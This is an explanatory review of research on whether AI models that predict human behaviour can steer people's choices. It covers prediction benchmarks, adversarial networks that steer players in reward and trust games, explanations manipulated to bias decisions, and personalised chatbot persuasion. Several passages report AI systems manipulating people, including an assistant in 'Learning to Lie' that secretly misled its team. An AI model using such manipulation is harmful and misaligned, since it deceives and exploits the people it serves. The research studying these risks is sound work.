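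The most ambitious proposal is the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. People could use it for research, or to estimate the risk that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that risk was too high. Training would reward it for giving the probabilities that the data support, whatever effect its answers might have, which in terms of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula means rewarding learning and not steering.

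This seems a sound way to remove the incentive, if developers can keep later training and selection from bringing it back, but it doesn't remove the influence. When several answers would each come true if given, the data alone don't determine which to give, so the designers would need a further rule, such as assuming that nobody reads the answer.

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems that act will be more useful than ones that only predict and will learn faster, since they can choose what to observe and compute, so companies will have strong reasons to build them. Evan Hubinger and colleagues point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a system asked to predict a future document might predict one written by a dangerous AI, and so reproduce that AI's advice.

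People can also easily turn a good predictor into part of an agent. Someone could use a Scientist AI to choose messages for a particular voter, much as the magazine used its model to choose renewal letters. The AI would only make interventional predictions, and the person would use them to steer the voter.

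## How well do AI systems predict what people will do?

AI systems predict the average effect of an intervention on a group fairly well, but they predict what individuals will do poorly outside some well-studied laboratory tasks. The argument that predicting people makes it possible to steer them assumes that AI systems "predict people closely", which can mean three things. For example, a magazine might forecast what share of its subscribers will renew, how many more would renew if it sent a certain letter, or whether a particular subscriber will renew.

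A model can be good at predicting how many people will do something but bad at predicting who will do it or how an intervention will change the number. Suppose 50 per cent of subscribers renew without a letter and 52 per cent renew with one. A model that predicts 50 per cent in both cases is off by at most two points, but it misses the letter's entire effect. A model that predicts both shares exactly might still be unable to predict which subscribers will renew. The title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes a similar point about language models whose simulated answers look like real ones.

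### The average response of a group

In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 258 experiments on everyday reasoning that people had already done. Many of the questions, such as how much blame someone deserves when several people contributed to an accident, have no right answer. The researchers compared the models' average answers with people's using R², which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step across questions and 0 if they are unrelated. The best scores were 0.59 for written experiments, 0.58 for those with pictures and 0.43 for those with video.

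To find out how much could be predicted at all, Wu and colleagues split the human participants into random halves and compared the halves' averages. After they corrected for the smaller samples, R² was above 0.9 for all three kinds of experiment. They also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people, whose averages matched the originals with an R² of 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.62 on the same experiments. So the models predict a group's averages much less accurately than another group's averages do.

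Larger models did better, but the improvement since 2024 has been much slower than in mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because developers can easily train models on problems with checkable answers, which questions about blame don't have. The newest models they tested date from April 2026, so current ones may score higher. Training on human data also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. The best model's predictions for completely new studies matched the spread of people's answers 36 per cent better.

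### The difference an intervention makes

One way to forecast an intervention's effect is to have a language model play the participants in an experiment. The model answers as a range of people who have seen a message and as a range of people who haven't, and the difference between the two groups' average answers is the predicted effect. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues did this with GPT-4 for 70 US survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects on a total of 119,330 people.

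*AI Forecasting*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters. The accuracy remained high for unpublished experiments, so GPT-4 can't simply have remembered the results.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. If every prediction were twice the real effect, the correlation would still be 1. Ziyan Cui and colleagues found distorted effect sizes when they repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the *interactions*, in which the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a discount works on new subscribers but not on long-standing ones. Anyone tailoring messages to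 their readers has to predict interactions.

Another study tested how well GPT-4 could predict the outcomes of published field experiments, which take place in people's ordinary lives. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that its accuracy was roughly 78 per cent, but lower for studies on gender or those done outside the West.

The strongest evidence so far comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which tested much newer models on trials whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models read the plan researchers had registered before each trial and forecast each effect directly, without role-playing the participants. The sample contained 1,459 effects from 36 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was eligible for 862 of them, from 21 papers released since May 2026.

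Half of Astra's forecasts were within about 0.05 standard deviations of the reported effect. For a study of subscription renewals in which half of subscribers normally renew, that would be an error of less than three percentage points. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

Part of this error comes from the trials themselves, which measure effects imprecisely because they include a limited number of people. Vivalt could subtract this part for about 60 per cent of the forecasts. Astra's remaining error on those was 0.0145, about 62 per cent lower than the 0.038 from always predicting no effect. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did almost as well. The models' stated uncertainty was also about right. For five of the six, ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time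 did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time.

These are interventional predictions about trials whose results were new to the models, though many of the interventions presumably resembled earlier ones. Vivalt warns that trials with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. The study also compared the models with simple rules, not with human experts. Still, it is good evidence that a model trained largely on text can learn what many interventions do.

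### One person's next choice

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built to predict individual choices in psychology experiments. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Centaur reads the instructions and the person's choices and winnings so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

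The team tested Centaur on people left out of its training data. On average (using the geometric mean), Centaur assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made. The figure was about 57 per cent for the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

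Centaur also did well on some tasks that were not in its training data. When researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, it assigned people's choices a typical probability of 60 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a specialised model. On logical reasoning questions, which the team had deliberately excluded from training, the figure was 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for Llama.

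Critics have questioned whether Centaur follows the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, and separately replaced them with an instruction to always choose option J. Centaur's predictions got worse both times but still beat those of the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of the tasks, they did so even when Centaur was given only the list of past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat a choice.

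The misleading instruction may be a weaker test than it seems, because a sensible forecaster would have ignored it after seeing the records that followed, which showed people choosing other options too. An outside researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* thought four tasks don't refute the wider project but do shift the burden of proof. The criticism matters for steering because a persuader changes the situation, and a model that mainly extends a person's habits may miss the effect of that change.

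Centaur also has trouble when it isn't given a real person's choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. People notice and switch machines within several rounds. The rule "they will do what they did last time" predicts nearly all of a person's choices in this game, but a player who followed it would never switch.

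Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. On another slot-machine task, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored and scored much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that it missed how people's choices depend on the number of rounds left.

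Simulated participants can still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments on Centaur alone. The paper tested such theories against ten human experiments and reports that they can carry over to real people. A chatbot that sees a reply after every message might need to predict only one step ahead, which Centaur does well. Planning ten messages ahead would require a model that stays realistic when it runs without real replies.

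### Simulated versions of particular people

Laboratory choices are repetitive, and Centaur is given a person's earlier choices in the same task. Predicting how someone will answer a kind of question they haven't faced before is harder. Researchers have tried to do this with *digital twins*, language models given a lot of information about a particular person and asked to answer as that person would.

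Joon Sung Park and colleagues built AI simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, the simulations reproduced people's answers to a long-running American survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This measure accounts for people's inconsistency. If someone repeats only 80 per cent of their answers, a simulation that matches 68 per cent of their answers scores 85 per cent.

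Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that it is unclear how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. They ran a harder test, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. Each person's digital twin received that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, abilities, preferences and background. Accuracy here is 100 per cent minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a percentage of the scale's length.

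| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy was 75 per cent, only 12 percentage points higher than random answers would achieve. Adding the 500 answers to the 14 demographic facts made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy. It did help the twins rank people, but the correlation was only 0.20, which is weak. If a question divides people evenly and the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, about 56 per cent of the people the twins place in the top half belong there, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

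Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations because they calculated them across questions for each person. Nearly everyone would rather have a free magazine than an expensive one, so a model can score well on that measure by giving everyone the same typical answers. To judge whether a model can pick out the subscribers who will renew, the magazine needs the correlation across people.

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted people:

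- Their answers varied too little, with a smaller spread than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They relied on demographic stereotypes, so their answers were closer to those of models that knew only the demographic facts than to those of the real people.
- They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics.
- They leaned towards certain views, such as trusting other people and accepting the use of algorithms in hiring.
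- They were too rational and well informed.

The twins also did better with familiar interventions than with new ones. People tend to keep the default option, and the twins showed this strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, so they may have been repeating a published result. Vivalt's newer models did forecast new trials well, perhaps partly because they predicted the effects directly.

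Changing the language model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, but the highest correlation in any version was 0.23, with the older GPT-4.1. Much of the limit seems to come from the information available about each person. When the team trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers and gave it up to 650 other people's responses to the question it had to predict, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Other information, such as a record of what someone has bought, might allow better predictions, but these results suggest that a more capable language model would not be enough by itself.

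### Customers who would have walked away

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real people deciding whether to spend money, because people answering surveys have nothing at stake. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the parent's profile and the real conversation up to a certain point, and asked it to write the parent's next message. Another model classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying, on a five-stage scale from resisting to deciding.

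The simulated customers showed more interest than the real ones. Among parents who didn't buy, 25 per cent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked how much the service cost. On average, the simulation overestimated the interest of parents who didn't buy by 0.40 of a stage, but that of eventual buyers by only 0.09.

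Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient changed these errors to +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other. But even an ideal simulation would show some error in opposite directions for the two groups. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, and one now leaves while the other asks the price and buys. An ideal simulation would produce each reply half the time, so its simulated parents would on average be keener than the first parent and less keen than the second. When the two groups are weighted by their real shares of customers, the instruction reduced the average error from about 0.31 of a stage to 0.02. So it may have largely fixed the average, though the model still couldn't predict which customers would leave.

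Chen's other main result compares real and simulated customers without sorting them by what they did later. After a sales pitch, 45 per cent of real customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 75 per cent of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were nearly the same. The simulation was least accurate just after the agent tried to persuade someone. A company that used it to choose sales tactics would overrate pitches, much as a search through any flawed model tends to find its mistakes. The study covers one service, and no human checked the classifications, but the same excess of interest among non-buyers appeared when a second model did the classifying.

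### The predictions that steering needs

Steering people requires forecasts of the difference an intervention will make, and these are now the most impressive of the three kinds of forecast. After allowing for error in the trials themselves, Astra's typical error was about 0.12 standard deviations. That is roughly as accurate as a trial with about 140 people in each group. So someone who can't run a trial could learn a good deal from a forecast, such as which of several very different policies is likely to work.

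Choosing between similar messages requires more precision. If half of subscribers normally renew, 0.12 standard deviations is six percentage points. A forecast could therefore easily misrank two letters whose effects differ by only two points, unless its errors for both were similar. A magazine with millions of subscribers could still steer them as a group by testing the most promising letters in a large trial.

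Someone who wants to control a particular person needs to know how that person would respond to each possible message. Predicting this combines the two hardest tasks, telling individuals apart and predicting interactions. The twins' correlation of 0.20 was for answers to survey questions, and predicting how much a message would change each person's answer is probably even harder.

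## Have predictive models of people been used to steer their choices?

Researchers have used predictive models to steer people's choices in several experiments, most of them simple games played for small sums. They trained a model to predict what people would choose, used it to find inputs that would produce the choices they wanted, and tried those inputs on new people. People's choices shifted in the intended direction, but in the most studied game, a handwritten rule did about as well as the model.

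### Training one network to steer another

The most direct test is in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). In the first game, a person chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, the person sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. One square is secretly the target, and the aim is to make the person choose it as often as possible.

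Steering people would be trivial if the system could reward the target every time, so it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. It sets whether each square will pay out before each choice. Someone who always chose the same square would earn 25 cents, whichever square it was. The system can influence people only through the timing of rewards, because they never see what the square they didn't choose would have paid.

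Dezfouli and colleagues first used a small *recurrent network*, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. They trained it to predict each next choice made by 484 people who had played under ordinary reward schedules. The experimenters had fixed those schedules in advance, so the rewards did not depend on what the players did. This made the players' records much more informative about the effects of rewards than the chemical tank's records were about the effects of its valve.

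In the second stage, they froze the predictor and used reinforcement learning to train another network, the *adversary*, to steer it. In each round, the adversary received the predictor's memory, the round number and a count of the rewards already assigned. It then put a reward on both squares, one or neither. It scored a point whenever the simulated player chose the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, so the team didn't train the adversary on real people.

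The third stage used both networks on 157 new people. The predictor updated its memory from each person's real choices, and the adversary used that memory to set the next rewards. These people chose the target 70 per cent of the time, even though the equal rewards gave them no reason to choose it more than 50 per cent of the time. The simulated players had chosen it 76.4 per cent of the time.

The team worked out the adversary's tactics by watching it play against the predictor. The adversary usually began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. It also rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later without changing the player's choices much. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

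The adversary used a different strategy against players who tended to alternate between squares. When these players tried the non-target square and got nothing, they usually went back to the target on the next turn. The adversary put a reward on the non-target square on that turn, so the players missed it.

### Mistakes and trust

The second game tested whether the method could make people commit errors. People saw 350 shapes one after another and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90 per cent, but not for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It worked in open loop, without receiving any information about how a particular person was responding.

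The 139 people who saw the shapes in the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw them in random order. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes with them. It couldn't put them all there, because people would then have had to stay alert only briefly. The team recruited these 139 people later than those whose data trained the predictor, so some of the difference in errors could come from who took part.

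In each of the third game's ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee. The training data came from 232 people whose trustee had returned random amounts, which is close to a randomised trial of how repayments affect trust.

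Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to equalize the two players' total earnings. The first had to win people's trust before exploiting it. If someone invested only 4 units in an early round, the adversary might return 9 of the resulting 12, leaving them with 25 units instead of 20. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

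The fair adversary also encouraged people to invest, because the two players cannot earn equal amounts in a round if the investor sends fewer than 5 units. If the investor sends 10, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, so both end the round with 20.

Both adversaries worked on new people. The selfish one earned more than a trustee who repaid at random, and the fair one left a smaller gap between the players' earnings. But random repayment is a weak baseline, and the team didn't compare the selfish adversary with an experienced human trustee or with a simple rule such as returning half until the last few rounds.

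### The gap between steering a model and steering people

In the game with the squares, the adversary raised the share of target choices above an even split by 26.4 percentage points for simulated players and by 20 points for real people, about three quarters as much. The trust game adversaries also did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

To see how much this depends on the predictor, the researchers repeated the procedure with artificial players. These players followed *Q-learning*, a standard rule in which a player keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually chooses the option with the higher estimate. The researchers trained a predictor on the players' choices, without giving it the rule, and then trained an adversary against that predictor.

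| Adversary trained to steer | Tested on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Model of people | The same model | 76.4% |
| Model of people | New people | 70% |
| Model of Q-learners | The same model | 73.8% |
| Model of Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Model of people | Model of Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learners | Model of people | 58.1% |

The adversary steered the artificial players almost as well as it had steered the model of them. So steering learned on an imitation can work almost as well on the original if the imitation is good enough. The adversary lost most of its influence when it faced a kind of player it had not trained on. Both results come from simulations, and nobody tried the Q-learning adversary on real people.

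Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the loss with real people might partly reflect differences between the people who supplied the training data and those in the test. They also warn about distribution shift. The predictor learned from ordinary games, but the adversary creates unusual ones, where the predictor may be wrong. A search also tends to exploit a model's mistakes. To limit this problem, the team kept the predictor small, with at most ten memory units.

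As a remedy, they also suggest retraining the predictor on the choices of people who have faced the adversary, training a new adversary, and repeating the process. They conjecture that this will often converge on the desired behaviour. If so, a company that can keep experimenting on its users could narrow the gap over time.

### A hand-written rule that did as well

The game with the squares came from a contest announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The contest was meant to test whether mathematical models of choice could influence people better than psychological rules of thumb. Researchers could submit either a reward schedule fixed in advance or a program that adapted to each player, with the same limit of 25 rewards for each option.

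There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, far too many to test on people, but a model can be used to search for a good one. Dan and Loewenstein showed this with simulated Q-learners. A rule of thumb, putting the target's rewards first and the other option's last, led the learners to choose the target 55 per cent of the time. A fixed schedule designed with the correct model raised this to 64 per cent, and an adaptive program raised it to 70 per cent. When the designer used a different model of learning, the figures were 53 and 52 per cent, both below the rule of thumb's 55.

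The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem wrote the winning entry by hand and describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). The entry relied on the idea that people like regular patterns and will stay with an option to see a pattern continue.

At first, their program rewarded every second click on the target. After 11 rounds it rewarded every third click, later every fourth and then every fifth, so that the player always had a new pattern to discover. If the player tried the other option, the pattern paused until the player returned to the target. The program placed most of the other option's rewards on turns when the player was about to complete the pattern and collect a reward from the target, and left the rest for the end of the game.

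In tests of two nearly identical versions of this program, 262 people chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. That was a higher rate than any other entry achieved, fixed or adaptive, and about five percentage points above the best fixed schedule.

This is almost the same as the 70 per cent that Dezfouli and colleagues achieved with two neural networks. The figures come from different groups of people, and with samples of this size a real difference of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. But they suggest that steering people this far in this game didn't require a learned predictor. The hand-written program also contained a very simple forecast, that a player one click away from an expected reward won't switch.

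The result doesn't show that predictive models are useless. The winning program could react to each player, which the fixed schedules couldn't. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, reacting added about six percentage points even when the designer had the correct model, so feedback alone might explain the winner's lead over the best fixed schedule. Feedback can't explain the lead over the other adaptive entries, but those may have used poor models.

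A learned model can also help people find a good rule that they then write by hand. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate players in a game where a group shares a common pool of resources. Players who receive resources can return some with interest or keep everything. The team then trained a planner to divide the pool in order to maximize the imitation players' total earnings.

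The planner also raised the earnings of real groups. It was more generous when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to people who kept everything. According to the 2024 preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the team studied this policy and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to the players. It performed about as well, and the players preferred it.

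*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar planner that learned in simulation to recommend which members of a group should be connected. By the end of the game, real groups with the planner cooperated 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose connections never changed. The planner was more conciliatory towards uncooperative people than earlier strategies, which had separated them from cooperative people.

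The same methods can damage a group. In *Learning to Lie*, three people answered trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant that was secretly trying to make them fail. The assistant used a model of how their trust in it rose and fell to decide how to mislead them. It harmed the team both when the model was based on earlier literature and when it was learned from data.

### Changing the explanation instead of the advice

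People increasingly make decisions with AI advice, which may come with an explanation. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether a model of people's decisions could be used to steer those decisions by changing only the explanation.

Participants made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In two other tasks, they looked for political bias and toxic language in short texts. They saw the AI system's answer and a score for each piece of information, which supposedly showed how much that piece had counted for or against the answer.

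Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 272 people and, for each task, trained a small neural network to predict them. The networks predicted 65 to 79 per cent of decisions correctly. The researchers then searched for explanation scores that would make a network predict the decision they wanted. They left the AI system's answer unchanged and tried to find scores whose sum supported it.

In one experiment, researchers altered explanations to make people's decisions unfair. For example, they pushed participants to judge that men had high incomes and women had low ones. Compared with two standard kinds of explanation, the altered explanations widened the gap between men and women in how often participants wrongly judged someone to be a high earner. They also widened the gap between Black and white defendants in how often participants wrongly predicted reoffending.

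Li and Yin measured unfairness in two ways in each of the four tasks. They report statistically significant increases in three of the eight comparisons and a marginal one in a fourth.

Li and Yin also used this method to improve decisions. They set the target to the answer most likely to be right, as estimated by combining human and AI judgement. The resulting explanations made participants more accurate on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, spotting toxic language, participants were already right more than 80 per cent of the time.

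Participants generally rated the altered explanations as clear and useful as the standard ones, and Li and Yin conclude that people mostly fail to notice the manipulation. That seems likely, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with, and the survey didn't ask whether they suspected tampering. In the task on toxic language, people who saw the harmful explanations trusted the AI system less than people who saw one of the standard kinds.

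A predictor that was wrong about at least a fifth of individual decisions was still good enough to shift decisions across a group. It is unclear how much the predictor contributed. Li and Yin mention earlier work in which researchers misled people with explanations altered by hand, for instance by hiding sensitive information such as race. Their own experiment didn't compare its explanations with hand-altered ones, so it doesn't show that the predictor found better explanations than a thoughtful person would have.

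### When advice could control a decision completely

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, ask when an algorithm that advises a person could completely control that person's decisions. In their model, the algorithm gives a recommendation between 0 and 1, and the person uses a fixed rule to turn it into a decision, also between 0 and 1. The algorithm has full control if, in every case, some recommendation leads to its target decision.

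Suppose a loan manager underestimates the high probabilities an algorithm reports. When the algorithm reports an 80 per cent chance that an applicant will repay, the manager acts as if the chance were 67 per cent. If it reports 94 per cent instead, the manager acts as if the chance were 80 per cent. An algorithm with a model of how the manager adjusts probabilities can choose what to report to produce any given decision.

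The condition of reach applies here too, so control fails if the desired decision lies outside the range the person will consider. If the manager never treats a certain kind of applicant as more than 60 per cent likely to repay, no recommendation will produce an estimate of 80 per cent. This may be a serious obstacle in practice, since Xu and Dean cite studies in which risk scores had little overall effect on judges' bail and sentencing decisions.

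The algorithm also has to learn the person's rule. Xu and Dean prove that, under fairly general assumptions, it can do this from past decisions, even if all its past recommendations were honest. It needs cases that looked the same to the person but received different recommendations. For example, if a manager considers only an applicant's sex and reported credit score, the algorithm can learn how the manager responds to the score by comparing the manager's decisions about two women with different scores.

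This result assumes that the person's decisions contain no randomness and that the person knows nothing the algorithm doesn't. Xu and Dean present it as a best case for the algorithm. A real manager who has met the applicant would be harder to model and control.

The manager might also realise what the algorithm is doing. Suppose the manager deliberately favours some applicants by doubling the odds of repayment that the algorithm reports, so that a 50 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 1) becomes 67 per cent (2 to 1). The algorithm can cancel this by reporting 33 per cent. Once the manager works out that 33 means 50, he multiplies the odds by four to get back to 67. The algorithm then has to report 20 per cent, and after the next round 11 per cent. If this continues, the reports for nearly all applicants approach zero and the manager can no longer learn anything from them.

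Xu and Dean show that if both sides foresee all this, the algorithm will give only coarse information. Suppose every true value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the manager always prefers a decision 0.1 higher than the algorithm's target. The algorithm can then credibly report only whether the value is above or below 0.7. The manager will choose 0.95 if it is above and 0.45 if it is below. At a true value of exactly 0.7, both decisions are equally far from the algorithm's target, so misreporting would not bring the decision any closer to it.

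The manager's average decision in this example is 0.6, which is 0.1 above the average true value, as the manager wants. The algorithm's advice affects which cases get the higher decision but doesn't shift the average. If the algorithm's target decision differed from the manager's by 0.25 or more, the manager would learn nothing from its advice. Someone who fully understands an adviser's aims is therefore much harder to steer than someone who follows a fixed rule. None of the people in the experiments had been told that a system was being used to steer them.

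### Who is easiest to steer?

People varied widely around averages such as 70 per cent. The figures in Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' paper give a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points for the share of choices that went to the target. If these shares roughly followed a bell curve, about one person in eight chose the target less than half the time, even with the best program in the contest.

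George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Attractor Inversion* that such differences can be predicted before the steering starts. They fitted recurrent networks with only four memory units to people's choices in a two-option game and a go/no-go game. Because the networks were so small, the researchers could map where a player's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening.

Under ordinary conditions, a player who kept getting no reward from an option would end up with about a 44 per cent chance of choosing it (log-odds of −0.24). For a player facing an adversary, the chance would be about 75 per cent (log-odds of 1.11). George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes how people respond to later rewards, instead of just influencing each choice separately. They propose checking users' records for such changes to detect a company that is secretly steering people with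 rewards.

The preference a player settled on at baseline correlated with the player's susceptibility at −0.60. The 36 per cent of players classed as resistant had been close to indifferent between the options at baseline.

This kind of correlation can be misleading because, if susceptibility means how far someone's preference moved, people who start with a low preference have more room to rise. Even if starting and final preferences were unrelated, the correlation between the starting preference and the change would be about −0.7, provided the starting and final preferences varied equally. A stronger test would be to label new players as susceptible or resistant first, and then see whether the adversary steers the susceptible players further.

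### What these games leave untested

The stakes in these games were tiny. People facing the winning program in the contest earned about 25 cents, roughly what they would have earned by clicking at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly earned about 28 cents, and the rest averaged 24.6, so being steered may have cost people three or four cents. Someone choosing a mortgage has much more reason to compare the alternatives, and would probably notice a better offer that someone clicking for a few seconds would miss.

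The players also had no reason to prefer either square before the game began. Getting a person with no preference to choose one square 70 per cent of the time instead of 50 is probably much easier than changing a settled opinion or habit. With only two options, the adversary had just four possible moves in each round. A system that could offer a person thousands of products or messages would have more ways to steer their choices, but it would need far more data to predict the effect of each.

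A game of 100 clicks gives people little time to work out what is happening. The experiment ended with the game, so it didn't test whether players would still have preferred the target the next day, or whether the same trick would have worked on them again. If people learn from being steered, the 70 per cent figure might fall with practice.

The games also gave the adversary an unusual advantage, because it controlled every reward the player received. People outside a laboratory can ask a friend or go to a competitor. But the adversary had to reward both options equally, which made steering harder than it often is in life. A shop that wants people to buy its own brand can discount that brand alone.

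None of these experiments tested persuasion by conversation, where a system can choose among vastly more possible inputs and the person can argue back.

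## Does knowing more about a person make conversational AI more persuasive?

Giving conversational AI more information about a person makes it only slightly more persuasive, according to the largest experiment on the question. This is surprising if persuasion depends on predicting how a particular listener will react, because a chatbot given someone's age, politics and reasons for an opinion should then do much better than one that starts with none of this information.

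Some earlier evidence suggested that knowing more about a person does make AI more persuasive. In a series of studies with 1,788 people, reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit a reader's psychological profile influenced people significantly more than generic ones. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting, and the best-known result in favour of personalisation has recently become weaker.

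### Debates with GPT-4

That result comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people take part in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person's opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

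When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people without such data. The average difference was about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Without the data, the odds were 22 per cent higher with GPT-4 than with a human opponent, which could easily be chance. Having the data did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

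The paper originally reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it, which is the comparison that tests whether the data helped. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 49 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 3 per cent fall to a 128 per cent rise. So the trial is good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than ordinary people, but it doesn't establish that the data was the reason.

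### A much larger comparison

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The average version of the chatbot shifted opinion by 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

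The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They put the person's initial rating and written reasons into the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations labelled with these and nine further facts, such as age and party. Finally, they used the same information to help choose between possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Other changes mattered more:

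| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Giving it personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train it | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a model of persuasion to choose its replies (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 |

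The gain from personalisation is too consistent to be chance, and it might be useful to a campaign that talks to millions of people. But it is only about a twentieth of the average effect, so most of the persuasion came from something else.

### How both results could arise

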